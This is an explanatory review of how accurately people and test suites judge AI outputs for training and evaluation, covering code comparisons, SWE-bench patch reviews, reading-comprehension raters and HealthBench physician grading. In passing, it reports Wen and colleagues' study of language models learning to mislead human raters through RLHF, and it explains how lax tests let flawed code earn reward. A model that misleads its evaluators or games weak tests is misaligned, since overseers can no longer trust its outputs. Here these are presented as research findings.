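Eighteen software developers judged the pairs. Two thirds had degrees in computer science, and nearly all had programmed for more than two years. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority view counted. If they called the two programs equal, the pair earned half a point. The developers scored 84.9% on which program worked, 74.9% on which was faster and 59.7% on which was more secure.

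The half points hide something important. Liu and colleagues also report the range that undecided pairs leave open, so it is possible to separate them from the mistakes:

| Question | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Score with half points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which program works? | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Which is faster? | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Which is more secure? | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

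The developers scored lowest on security, but they hardly ever chose the wrong program. In nearly three quarters of the pairs, they saw no difference. A reward model trained only on the pairs they did decide would have little data, but 87% of its labels would be correct, so it would learn the right preference.

That depends on letting raters answer "equal". If the developers had been forced to choose and had picked at random in the undecided pairs, about 60% of all their choices would have been right. But if they had chosen the vulnerable program in more than 63% of those pairs, perhaps because it was shorter, most of the labels would have favoured the vulnerable program. We can't tell from Liu and colleagues' data which way the developers would have leaned.

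The results on speed are more worrying. The developers reached a decision on most of these pairs, and the majority was wrong in a fifth of them. They may share a misconception about what makes programs slow, but three people who were each right 70% of the time and erred independently would produce roughly the same majority record, leaving ties aside. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know whether the wrong answers cluster on certain kinds of program.

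The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. None reported low confidence on any of the three questions. They reported "very high" confidence more often about security (19.2%) than about speed (11.3%), although they scored much lower on security. Filtering preference data by raters' stated confidence would have kept many of the wrong labels.

Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, and judging speed or security took about two minutes longer than judging correctness. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10 per pair, with three people judging each pair at California's minimum wage, which is surely less than a professional developer would accept. At that price, 50,000 comparisons would cost about $305,000. A large company could afford that, but the judgements would come from generalists assessing short exercises, and specialists wouldn't work for those wages.

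The language models of 2024 did worse than the developers at picking the working program, with a best score of 68.9%, but better at judging speed (81.2%) and far better at judging security (99.5%). Models beat people at finding errors in OpenAI's experiment, but the tasks were different. The developers here could test a short exercise by hand, and they mentioned manual testing in their notes as a reason for their confidence, while the models chose from the text alone. OpenAI's task of listing everything wrong with a longer program also rewarded reviewers for raising many complaints, which choosing between two programs doesn't do.

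The models' near-perfect security score is also weaker evidence against the developers than it seems. The scanner flags patterns that are usually dangerous, but a flagged line may be harmless in a particular program, and a developer who called the flagged and repaired versions equal would then have been right. The models' agreement with the scanner isn't independent confirmation, because they may have learned the patterns it flags and a model wrote every repair.

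McAleese and colleagues tested a harder version of the same choice. Contractors from their pool saw two solutions to a programming-competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to pick the one that passed without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. The researchers had to generate many attempts to find a passing solution to the hardest problems, and they conclude that with enough computing power they could produce pairs that people struggled to tell apart. The developers' 85% on short exercises is better read as accuracy on easier problems than as a general measure of how well people judge code.

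### Where taste comes in

Raters for a chat assistant usually say which answer they prefer overall, and programmers differ in what they prefer. Liu and colleagues used a fourth set of pairs to study overall preference. For each of 309 programming tasks, they selected two quite different solutions from a single model and asked three developers which they would use. They dropped the pairs on which the developers' choices conflicted or which the developers found equally good, leaving 145.

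Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) kept correctness out of the comparison as far as they could. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, they collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs in which both versions were supposed to work. The versions differed in how many comments they had (notes that explain the code to a reader), how far they split the work into separate functions, how readable they were, or how much time and memory they needed as the input grew. Three people rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), drawn from a group of 73 with computer science degrees and software engineering experience.

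To take part, raters had to get all eight pairs right in a test where they said, for example, which program had more comments. During the main task, the researchers also told them what the difference was. Raters who disagreed were therefore unlikely to have overlooked the difference.

The programmers disagreed a great deal. Two people's ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. Random ratings from 0 to 5, with each score equally likely, would differ by 1.94, though this is a rough comparison because people don't use all six points of the scale equally often. For comments, the gap was 1.93, so one programmer's view of a heavily commented program was almost no help in predicting another's. The programmers disagreed least about readability, where the gap was 1.49.

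The raters' disagreement mostly reflects real differences in taste, though this much disagreement on an ordinary project might lead a developer to suspect careless work. For a reward model trained to learn one preference for everyone, these differences amount to random noise, which does little harm as long as taste is unrelated to whether the program works.

There is some evidence that comments make models worse at telling working code from faulty code. Liu and colleagues trained small models on code without comments to choose between programs, much as a reward model does. When they put the comments back for the test, one model's accuracy at picking the working program fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suspect that attractive comments make faulty code look better. Neither study measured whether comments mislead people in the same way.

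Whether a judgment is a matter of taste or fact can also depend on the question. Liu and colleagues treat speed as having a right answer, while Mokhova and colleagues treat growth in time and memory as a preference. Both are reasonable, because the question of which program runs faster has one answer, but a programmer may prefer the slower one because it is easier to maintain. If raters choose an overall winner, a vote for the slower program could mean that they didn't notice the difference in speed or that they didn't care about it, and the reward model can't distinguish the two cases.

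An example from Mokhova and colleagues shows another limit of comparisons. It has two versions of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers (a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two), one with few comments and one with many. The three raters scored the example 5, 1 and 1. Both versions also contain a small bug: they crash if a user asks for number 0, because the function only checks for negative numbers. Choosing between the versions could not penalise this bug, because both have it. The same will happen in RLHF whenever a model makes the same mistake in both of the answers that a rater sees.

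### Maintainers judging newer models' patches

The programs in these experiments are short by today's standards, and models now often work on whole projects. OpenAI has since built a code-reviewing agent that can search a project and run its code. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that the CriticGPT work influenced this agent, but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The experiment's human results also come from those simpler tasks.

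METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied larger changes to real software in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and an automatic grader runs tests from the project to see whether the patch solves the problem. METR asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review such patches as if they had to accept them or request changes.

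Maintainers can be strict, so METR also had them judge 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68%. METR then divided the models' approval rates by this figure, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. The scores from maintainers also rose more slowly, by 9.6 points a year.

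The 68% approval rate means that maintainers, who are about the best-qualified judges a developer could find for this code, turned down about 15 of 47 patches that their projects had already accepted. If every patch had a single correct verdict, the average error rate for the two decisions would be at least half the rate of disagreement, or 16%. That assumption doesn't fully hold, because a project's standards can change and a reviewer who asks for a clearer variable name has not made an error. With only 47 patches, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted score of 50% in the example could be anywhere from about 43% to 63%.

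For each patch they rejected, the maintainers said whether the main reason was that it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was poor in quality. Better tests could in principle have caught the first two faults, but the third is partly a matter of taste. So the 24-point gap shows that passing the tests falls well short of what experts would accept, but it doesn't measure how often the tests are wrong.

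### When the answer key is wrong

A rater's measured accuracy depends on the gold labels, which for code often come from tests that people wrote. OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks in 2026 and found many faulty tests in both. The February audit covered SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench that software developers had checked by hand. The July audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered SWE-bench Pro.

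A test can be faulty in two ways. It can be too strict and fail correct programs, for example by requiring a particular wording for an error message that the task didn't specify. Or it can be too lax and pass flawed programs, as when the tests for the "/safedir" function don't include "/safedir-old".

An ordinary test could replace the exhaustive one for the 100 functions from the first section, of which 60 are safe and 40 are not. If ten of the safe functions fail it and ten of the unsafe ones pass, a rater who judges every function correctly will agree with the answer key on only 80 of them. The rater will also seem to have a false positive rate of 25%, because the key marks 40 functions as wrong and the rater accepts ten of those. A second rater who only tries the same inputs as the test will score 100% while accepting ten unsafe functions.

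If errors in the answer key are unrelated to the rater's own mistakes, they pull measured accuracy towards 50%, as random flips do in preference data. A rater who is right 90% of the time will score 82% against a key that is wrong 10% of the time. Some of the reported human error may therefore come from the key. In Liu and colleagues' pairs, developers picked the broken program 5.7% of the time, and a key that was wrong in one pair out of twenty could explain most of that. Key errors are less likely to explain the mistakes about speed, because developers were wrong in about 20% of those pairs and a key based on counting processor instructions should have fewer errors.

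The second rater in the example is the more dangerous case. People who test a program and people who write tests both tend to try the obvious inputs. When both overlook the same input, the rater's mistake is counted as correct, and measured accuracy is too high. Planted bugs avoid this problem because the contractor who added the bug knew it was there, so a reviewer could not get credit for missing it. This is a good reason to take OpenAI's result seriously even though its bugs were artificial.

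Faulty tests matter even more when developers use them to train models. The model writes many programs, a computer runs the tests, and the programs that pass earn a reward. No person rates the programs, so fatigue and tidy comments don't affect the verdict. But the same program will normally get the same verdict every time, so a fault in the test produces a systematic error.

A lax test gives a flawed program the same reward as a sound one, but training can still favour the flawed one because it is often simpler to write. Suppose a model's attempts at the prefix check pass the "/safedir" tests 95% of the time, while its attempts at the safer folder-by-folder comparison pass only 80% of the time because it makes more mistakes in the longer code. The prefix check then receives more reward on average, so training will make it more common.

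A test that is too strict causes a different problem, because it rejects correct programs. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task. If one attempt happens to use the wording that the test requires, only that attempt is rewarded, even though others are also correct. The model then learns to guess what the test's author had in mind, which may have little to do with what the user asked for.

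## Judging long passages and programs under a time limit

No automated test can determine what a character in a story fears most, or why a journalist chose a particular example. For questions like these, researchers usually treat the answer that careful readers agree on as correct. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions built this way. Its texts average about 5,000 tokens and are mostly science-fiction stories and magazine articles.

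Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of whom had a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a text and wrote ten questions, each with four possible answers. At least three other people then read the whole text and answered the questions without a time limit. The majority choice, counting the writer's answer as one vote, became the gold label. The researchers dropped the 12% of questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous.

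Five people also answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and options for as long as they liked, but then saw the text for only 40 seconds, enough to skim it or search for a word, and had five more seconds to choose. If most of the five were wrong, the question went into the "hard" half of the collection. Writers earned a bonus for each clear question that the timed readers got wrong, so they had a reason to write questions that couldn't be answered by skimming.

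The timed readers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Individuals without a time limit matched the gold label 91.2% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because their own votes helped set the label. In a fairer test, new readers answered 367 of the questions, and the majority vote of three readers was right on 93.5% of them (97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones).

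Because of the writers' bonus, 48.2% is probably lower than people's accuracy when skimming in general. The timed readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, and Pang and colleagues think the readers found better ways to search. A rater's accuracy under a short time limit therefore depends a good deal on how long they have done the job.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten minutes for a program

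The people who tested QuALITY answered its questions themselves rather than judging someone else's answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues turned the dataset into a rating task for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They kept two options per question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. A small language model picked one and wrote an argument for it. The rater saw the text, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to say which option was right.

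The texts in one part of QuALITY average 4,122 words, according to *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024). At an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute, a text of that length takes 17 minutes to read. In three minutes, a rater could read about a sixth of it.

In the other half of the study, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a model's solution to a programming problem was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program, but the researchers disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average.

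Wen and colleagues screened their raters. For the passages, they hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, through the freelancing site Upwork. After a trial of ten arguments each, they dropped the least accurate, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. For the programs, they hired 20 people who knew Python, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. They dropped people who submitted answers that read like ChatGPT's or who tested programs carelessly. An unscreened group would presumably have done worse.

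Raters gave their confidence that the model was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only ratings above 50% counted as approval. A rating of 50% ("not sure") therefore counted as a rejection, which was correct only when the model's answer was wrong.

Passage raters earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a mistaken one. For programs, a judgement made at full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if mistaken, and one made at 75% confidence earned $4 or $2. "Unsure" always earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, so raters had little financial reason to report their doubts. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" ratings, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

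The models had learned only to imitate human-written answers and programs, so the raters made the mistakes in this table before any reinforcement learning. There are two sets of passage questions because the researchers drew a separate sample for each of two training runs.

| Material | Time limit | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, set A | 3 minutes | 42.9% | 41.0% |
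| Passage questions, set B | 3 minutes | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 31.3% | 29.6% |

(The error rates rose after RLHF, though others dispute what that means.)

Random guessing would score 50% in every row, so passage raters did only seven to nine percentage points better than chance. If they either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they knew it in 14% to 18% of cases. On the same assumption, QuALITY's timed readers knew the answer 31% of the time, with less than a minute per text. The comparison is unfair to Wen and colleagues' raters, who faced only the most tempting wrong option and often a written argument for it. Still, it suggests that a couple of extra minutes with a long text may not help much when the rater also has an argument to assess.

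If these errors flipped ratings at random, the ratings would still favour right answers, but a developer would need roughly 30 to 50 times as many ratings as with perfect raters for the passage questions, and about seven times as many for the programs. The false positive rates are consistent with this on average, since raters accepted fewer than half of the wrong outputs. But most raters might still accept the wrong answer on some individual questions. The false positive rates are also based on only about 100 wrong outputs per row, so each could easily be off by ten points if every output got a single rating.

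### Raters who approve the same faulty programs

Random flips are a doubtful description of the mistakes about programs. In Wen and colleagues' figures, a rater's judgements had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the programs were correct, and a correlation of 0.63 with another rater's judgements. If the raters' errors were independent, the correlation between raters would be only 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24, so they probably tend to misjudge the same programs. (Wen and colleagues didn't draw this comparison themselves. They gave the two figures while checking an automatic substitute for human ratings.)

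Raters largely approved code that works on easy inputs. In a pilot study, people mostly judged a program by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore built an automatic substitute for human raters that approves any program that passes the two simplest tests supplied with the problem. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, higher than the 0.49 between those ratings and actual correctness.

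Two raters who tested the "/safedir" function this way would probably each try a file inside the folder and one somewhere else entirely. The faulty prefix check passes both tests, so both raters would approve the function.

Simple tests can't fully explain why raters agree. If raters agreed only because each in effect applied the automatic check, the correlation between them would be only about 0.35 (0.59 × 0.59), so they must have other habits in common. Wen and colleagues observed that raters often began by looking for lines likely to crash on unusual input, such as code that reads past the end of a list. A program without such lines would then pass this first check with all of them.

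This result is uncertain for two reasons. Wen and colleagues do not say which programs the correlations come from, or how many, so the 0.49 and the 0.63 may not describe comparable samples. Also, if half the programs were correct, an error rate of 31.3% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37, well below 0.49. The correlations may therefore come from different programs than the error rates, or from the five-step confidence scale instead of simple approval.

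Faulty tests could also make careful raters agree with each other but not with the answer key. They would explain the whole gap between 0.24 and 0.63 only if the key were wrong about one program in five (again assuming that half are correct). That is a high error rate, but OpenAI's audits of other coding benchmarks make it hard to rule out. The evidence that raters write a few simple tests is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much their errors overlap.

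### Checking summaries of stories and books

People judge long texts much better when they have more time and a narrower question. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of checking whether a summary is faithful, meaning it states only what the original text supports. Some of the summaries were of science-fiction stories of about 5,200 words, a little longer than the texts in QuALITY.

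When raters gave a whole story summary a single mark out of 100, the marks for the same summary had a standard deviation of 18.5 points. When they instead judged whether each clause was faithful, and the researchers averaged the verdicts, the standard deviation fell to 6.8. For summaries of biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. Much of the disagreement over whole summaries evidently came from having to combine many small judgements into one number.

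Krishna and colleagues also tested raters' accuracy by planting an error, such as a changed name or an added "not", in each of 50 clauses from human-written story summaries. Raters judged these along with 50 untouched clauses and were right 93% of the time, taking a median of 41 seconds per clause. They therefore missed at most 14% of the planted errors. At roughly ten words per clause, checking a typical summary would take about a quarter of an hour and cost $4 to $5 at the raters' pay of $15 to $20 an hour.

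These errors were probably easier to catch than many that models make. A wrong name contradicts a specific sentence that the rater can look up, and several raters searched for names this way, though nearly all said they had to read the entire source before judging anything. False clauses took the most searching, because a rater has to look through the whole text before concluding that nothing in it supports the claim. Highlighting the relevant sentences in advance didn't help overall; accuracy was 92%.

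A developer could save effort by having raters check only half of each summary. Krishna and colleagues found that this preserved most of the ranking of summaries but increased disagreement between raters by 30% to 40%. They add that it might miss problems in summaries with very few errors, which wasn't a concern at the time because models made so many. It is more of a concern now, because if a long summary contains one serious mistake, a rater who reads half of it has an even chance of missing the mistake.

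To avoid paying people to read whole novels, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired 14 people who had already read recently published books for pleasure. GPT-4 split 130 AI-written summaries of 26 books into 3,158 claims, and each reader checked the claims about a book against its text. The checking took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, or $40 per summary, not counting the time people had already spent reading.

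Readers marked 247 claims, or about 8%, as unfaithful. Kim and colleagues examined 205 of these and found that half could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, because no single sentence contradicted them. For example, a reader might have to infer from several scenes that a character isn't under pressure from his father.

For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second reader, who gave the same label as the first reader to 105 of 115 claims. That is 91.3% agreement, or 0.62 after correcting for chance, and it implies an average error rate of at least 4.3%. The researchers planted no errors, so their study can't show how many false claims both readers accepted.

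Checking claims one at a time also can't show what a summary leaves out, so a summary that skipped the book's central event would still get full marks if every claim in it were correct. In their general comments, the readers complained of important omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful of the models, and in 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Research reports in 2025 and 2026

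AI tools now write reports that draw on dozens of sources, which a rater must consult to check the report. *DeepFact* is the most direct measurement of how well experts do this. The academics in the study were right about 60.8% of the claims with known answers. The researchers made the false claims by altering sentences from real reports, using errors modelled on those AI tools make, and hid them among ordinary claims so that a quarter of all items were tests. They later revealed the hidden claims to the experts, who confirmed that the test items were sound.

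The hidden claims included four unsupported ones for every supported one, so a rater who rejected everything would have scored 80%, well above the experts. The experts' score implies that they failed to reject between 24% and 49% of the unsupported claims. The lower figure assumes they were wrong about every supported claim, which is hard to believe, and the higher figure assumes they were right about all of them. The true figure is probably closer to 49%.

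Other recent studies measured agreement instead. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues paid five experts with advanced degrees, four of them in computer science, about $31 an hour to rank three reports on the same question by overall quality. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes and cost roughly $25. The experts agreed 55.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 68% to 84% in three similar projects that Hwang and colleagues list, and was 79% in *DEER* (2025), a test of AI tools that write expert reports.

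Hwang and colleagues asked experts to follow their own preferences, so low agreement doesn't mean that the experts made factual mistakes. A single expert's ranking is still a poor guide to what another expert would prefer, even after 45 minutes of reading.

Raters can agree much more when asked a narrower question about the same kind of document. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten people with doctoral-level training judged whether 12 reports met a long list of requirements, a total of 3,695 judgements. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.84. But they were instructed to judge only what was in the report, without using outside knowledge, so a report that stated a required point clearly but falsely could have passed.

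Careful comparisons of long reports are also expensive. In *ReportLogic* (2026), a study of the quality of reasoning in such reports, three raters compared each pair, and the researchers paid about $28 per annotated pair. At that price, 50,000 comparisons would cost $1.4 million, compared with about $305,000 for the short Python exercises in Liu and colleagues' study. The $1.4 million would rise to $4.2 million if each rater received $28.

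Readers often cannot tell how much care went into a published rating. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 284 recent papers in which people rated long AI-written texts, and only about half included the guidelines that raters received. That may still be an improvement, because in Krishna and colleagues' survey of work from 2018 to 2022, nine of the 44 papers with human ratings of long summaries gave details of the instructions or the rating screen.

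Mei and colleagues' own work also illustrates how hard it is to check long documents. Three students read research papers and answered yes-or-no questions about them, mostly on whether the paper reported a particular detail. After three weeks of training, 81% of their answers matched the ones the two lead researchers had agreed on, and the agreement score was 0.51 after correcting for chance. The test covered only five papers, and the lead researchers could have been wrong. Still, these were simple questions about what a paper contained, and nobody was trying to mislead the students.

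### One reading for many judgements

Pang and colleagues' untimed readers spent 50 to 60 minutes on a text with 20 questions, or two and a half to three minutes per question, which is almost the same as the three-minute limit for Wen and colleagues' raters. But Pang and colleagues' readers used one full reading to answer all 20 questions. Wen and colleagues assigned questions at random, so a rater would usually have started each one with an unfamiliar text.

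Raters in the summary studies also saved time by judging many statements about the same text. Krishna and colleagues' raters needed a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds overall, because they came to know the story. Kim and colleagues' readers each checked about 120 claims about a book they already knew. A developer who sends raters a different long document with every pair of answers loses this advantage.

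Wen and colleagues' passage raters might not have been right about 90% of the time even if they had read the whole text. That figure comes from QuALITY's untimed readers, who never saw a fluent argument for the wrong option, so it doesn't show how well they would have resisted one. The gold labels also come from careful readers, so a mistake that most of them make would count as a correct answer. QuALITY therefore can't measure the mistakes careful readers share, only how far hurried readers fall short of careful ones.

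For programs, there is no untimed group for comparison. The raters spent an average of nine of their ten minutes, so many probably ran out of time. They could have used extra time to run more unusual tests or more of the same simple kind, but only the unusual tests would have exposed the bugs they were all missing.

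## Physicians grading medical answers

The closest thing to an answer key for medical advice is usually the opinion of other physicians, who often disagree. OpenAI collected many such opinions for HealthBench, a test of medical answers that it released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with the help of 262 physicians from 60 countries.

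The physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion describes one thing an answer might do, is either met or not met, and adds or subtracts a set number of points if met. Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a cough and asks when to worry. One criterion might give 8 points for naming trouble breathing as a reason to seek urgent care, a second might give 4 for asking the baby's age, and a third might subtract 8 for recommending cough medicine. An answer that names the warning sign but doesn't ask about age earns 8 of 12 points, or 0 if it also recommends cough medicine.

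A language model, GPT-4.1, normally does the grading. To check its grades, OpenAI had physicians grade answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer sends people to emergency care when they need it. The resulting file holds 60,896 grades from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and the physician records only whether the answer met that criterion.

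### How often physicians agree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed this file in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, and pairs of physicians grading the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. If two physicians each marked "met" at random 77% of the time, the overall rate, they would agree about 65% of the time, so the actual agreement of 78% gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.38. The conference reviewers in Leike's example did about equally well.

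OpenAI uses a different measure, macro F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of cases both graders mark as met, divided by the sum of their "met" counts. F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way, and macro F1 is the plain average of the two, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, got 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 cases.

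Two physicians with the average rates above would score about 0.69 against each other, so the model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves, as OpenAI also concludes. The 0.69 is the average of 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "not met". When one physician decides that an answer fails a criterion, a second physician confirms it only about half the time. If a developer used single grades to teach a model what to avoid, many of those grades would depend on which physician gave them.

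Agreement can also change with the model that wrote the answers, so a figure measured on one model may not hold for another. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians graded the same answers from 23 model runs on 250 cases. The first group was mostly residents (80 of 90), and the second was mostly attending physicians (39 of 45), who are more senior. Macro F1 between the groups, a measure of agreement, fell below 0.6 on 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but on more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

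### Splitting up the variance

Borgohain and Mariathas wanted to know where the differences between grades come from. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of the grades is p(1 − p), where p is the share of grades that are "met". The variance is zero when all grades are the same and largest when they are evenly divided. For the HealthBench grades it is about 0.18.

Variance decomposition divides this total among possible sources. If some physicians passed nearly every answer and others almost none, you could predict most grades by knowing who gave them, and the physician would account for most of the variance. If nearly all answers met certain criteria and failed others, the criterion would account for most of it.

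| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of each variance gives a typical difference in pass rates. A typical physician is about 6.6 percentage points stricter or more lenient than average, and a typical criterion is about 17 points easier or harder. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians whose grading habits were outliers, overall disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

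However, the 2.4% leaves out any mistake that all the physicians share, such as overlooking the same drug interaction.

The leftover 81.8% includes differences between the answers themselves, because Borgohain and Mariathas's calculation has no term for the answer. Some answers meet a criterion and others don't, and this adds to the leftover even when every physician agrees which are which. Borgohain and Mariathas instead interpret the leftover as two kinds of noise: a physician's particular reaction to a particular case, and inconsistency from one occasion to the next.

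The disagreement rate can be used to estimate roughly how much of the 81.8% leftover is disagreement. Half the rate, 0.11, is the variance among physicians who grade the same answer on the same criterion, or about 61% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves about 58% of the total as disagreement over particular cases. The other 23 or so points of the leftover, over a quarter of it, reflect differences between answers that physicians see in the same way.

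Hardly anything predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. The criterion explains 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. None of the 300 possible pairs of medical specialties differed reliably. Physicians agreed no more often on cases in their apparent specialty, which Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess from the cases each physician had graded. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a statistical model using features such as answer length could pick out the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

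This is mildly good news for training, because a reward model can only learn an error that correlates with recognisable features of the text. But the evidence is weak, because Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreements rather than mistakes.

### Two grades per case

Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every split is a tie. If one physician in eight would dissent on any given case, two graders would disagree about 22% of the time. They would disagree equally often if physicians were evenly divided on 44% of cases and unanimous on the rest. Adding a few graders would settle almost every case in the first situation, but the contested 44% in the second would remain unsettled however many were added. Because so few cases have a third grade, the data provide little evidence for distinguishing the two situations.

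No physician graded the same case twice, either, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies and repeated an earlier finding of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the leftover, but they are extrapolating from a different task.

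Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between, but this result is partly built into their method. They measured an answer's quality by its share of "met" grades, which is one half by definition when two physicians split on a case. To correct for this, they recalculated quality without the grades they were trying to explain, and it then accounted for 3.0% of the disagreement instead of 8.3%.

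### Whether an 11% error rate follows

If every criterion had one right verdict for each answer, at least 11% of the physicians' grades would be wrong, because the rule from the earlier section puts their average error rate at no less than half their 22% disagreement rate.

The objection is that many items have no right verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI's researchers roughly agree, calling disagreement "inherent in the exercise" and listing causes such as a physician's tolerance for risk or taste in communication style. Most of the criteria do leave room for opinion. Three language models classed 70% of them as normative, meaning that they concern what an answer should do more than whether a fact is right, though the models agreed only moderately on which ones.

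HealthBench allows a partial test of the objection. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the questions from parents, patients and clinicians by type of uncertainty. Some questions involved matters that medicine has not settled, while others were ambiguously worded or left out a detail that a physician would need. If physicians disagree because the medicine is unsettled, they should disagree more often on the first kind of question.

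| Kind of question | Cases | Physicians split | Half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 14.0% |

Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on the odds that physicians would split. It multiplied those odds by an estimated 1.01, and the margin of error allows a true split rate of about 11% to 16%. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds by 2.55, with a margin of error of 2.13 to 3.06.

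The usual form of the objection is therefore weak, but another form still stands. Suppose the parent asking about the cough does not give the baby's age. One physician may picture a newborn and judge the answer unsafe, while another pictures a one-year-old and passes it. Each verdict is right for the baby the physician has in mind, so counting either as an error seems unfair. However, a criterion on whether the answer should have asked for the age would have a right verdict.

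Two caveats apply to this result. Physicians can agree on whether an answer admits that the evidence is unsettled while disagreeing about the medicine itself. Also, the kind of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the disagreement by Borgohain and Mariathas's measure, so most disagreements must have another cause, even among questions with a detail missing.

The 6.6% for questions without any uncertainty is a better candidate for a minimum error rate than 11%, though differences in strictness could still account for some of it. Work on medical calculations points to a similar figure. Each step in a calculation is either correct or not, so experts checking the arithmetic and formulas would have had little room for differences of taste. Pairs of experts in *From Scores to Steps* (2025) agreed on 84.8% to 95.7% of their judgements, depending on the part of the calculation, so their average error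 rate was at least 2% to 8%.

### Mistakes that no criterion covers

Two physicians can agree that an answer meets a criterion even when the answer or the criterion is medically wrong. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing test built from clinical guidelines, argues that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence. Criticizing HealthBench helps make the case for the competing test, but agreement between physicians would not reveal such a fault.

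Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured a related weakness in HealthBench's grading. They took OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one clinical error into a copy of each answer. The errors came from a list of 13 kinds, including a wrong dose, a missed danger in combining treatments, and false reassurance about a serious symptom. HealthBench's automatic grader then scored the original and altered answers against the benchmark's criteria.

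The most common result was a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, the original beat the altered copy 59.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. On HealthBench Professional, a related test with about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the scores were close to useless for telling the two apart.

Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers to check that the errors mattered. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers of each answer agreed on this 69.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 84% when Farrow and colleagues excluded four kinds of error, such as invented evidence, that affect a reader's confidence more than the treatment. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that clinicians most firmly considered important and that the criteria most often missed.

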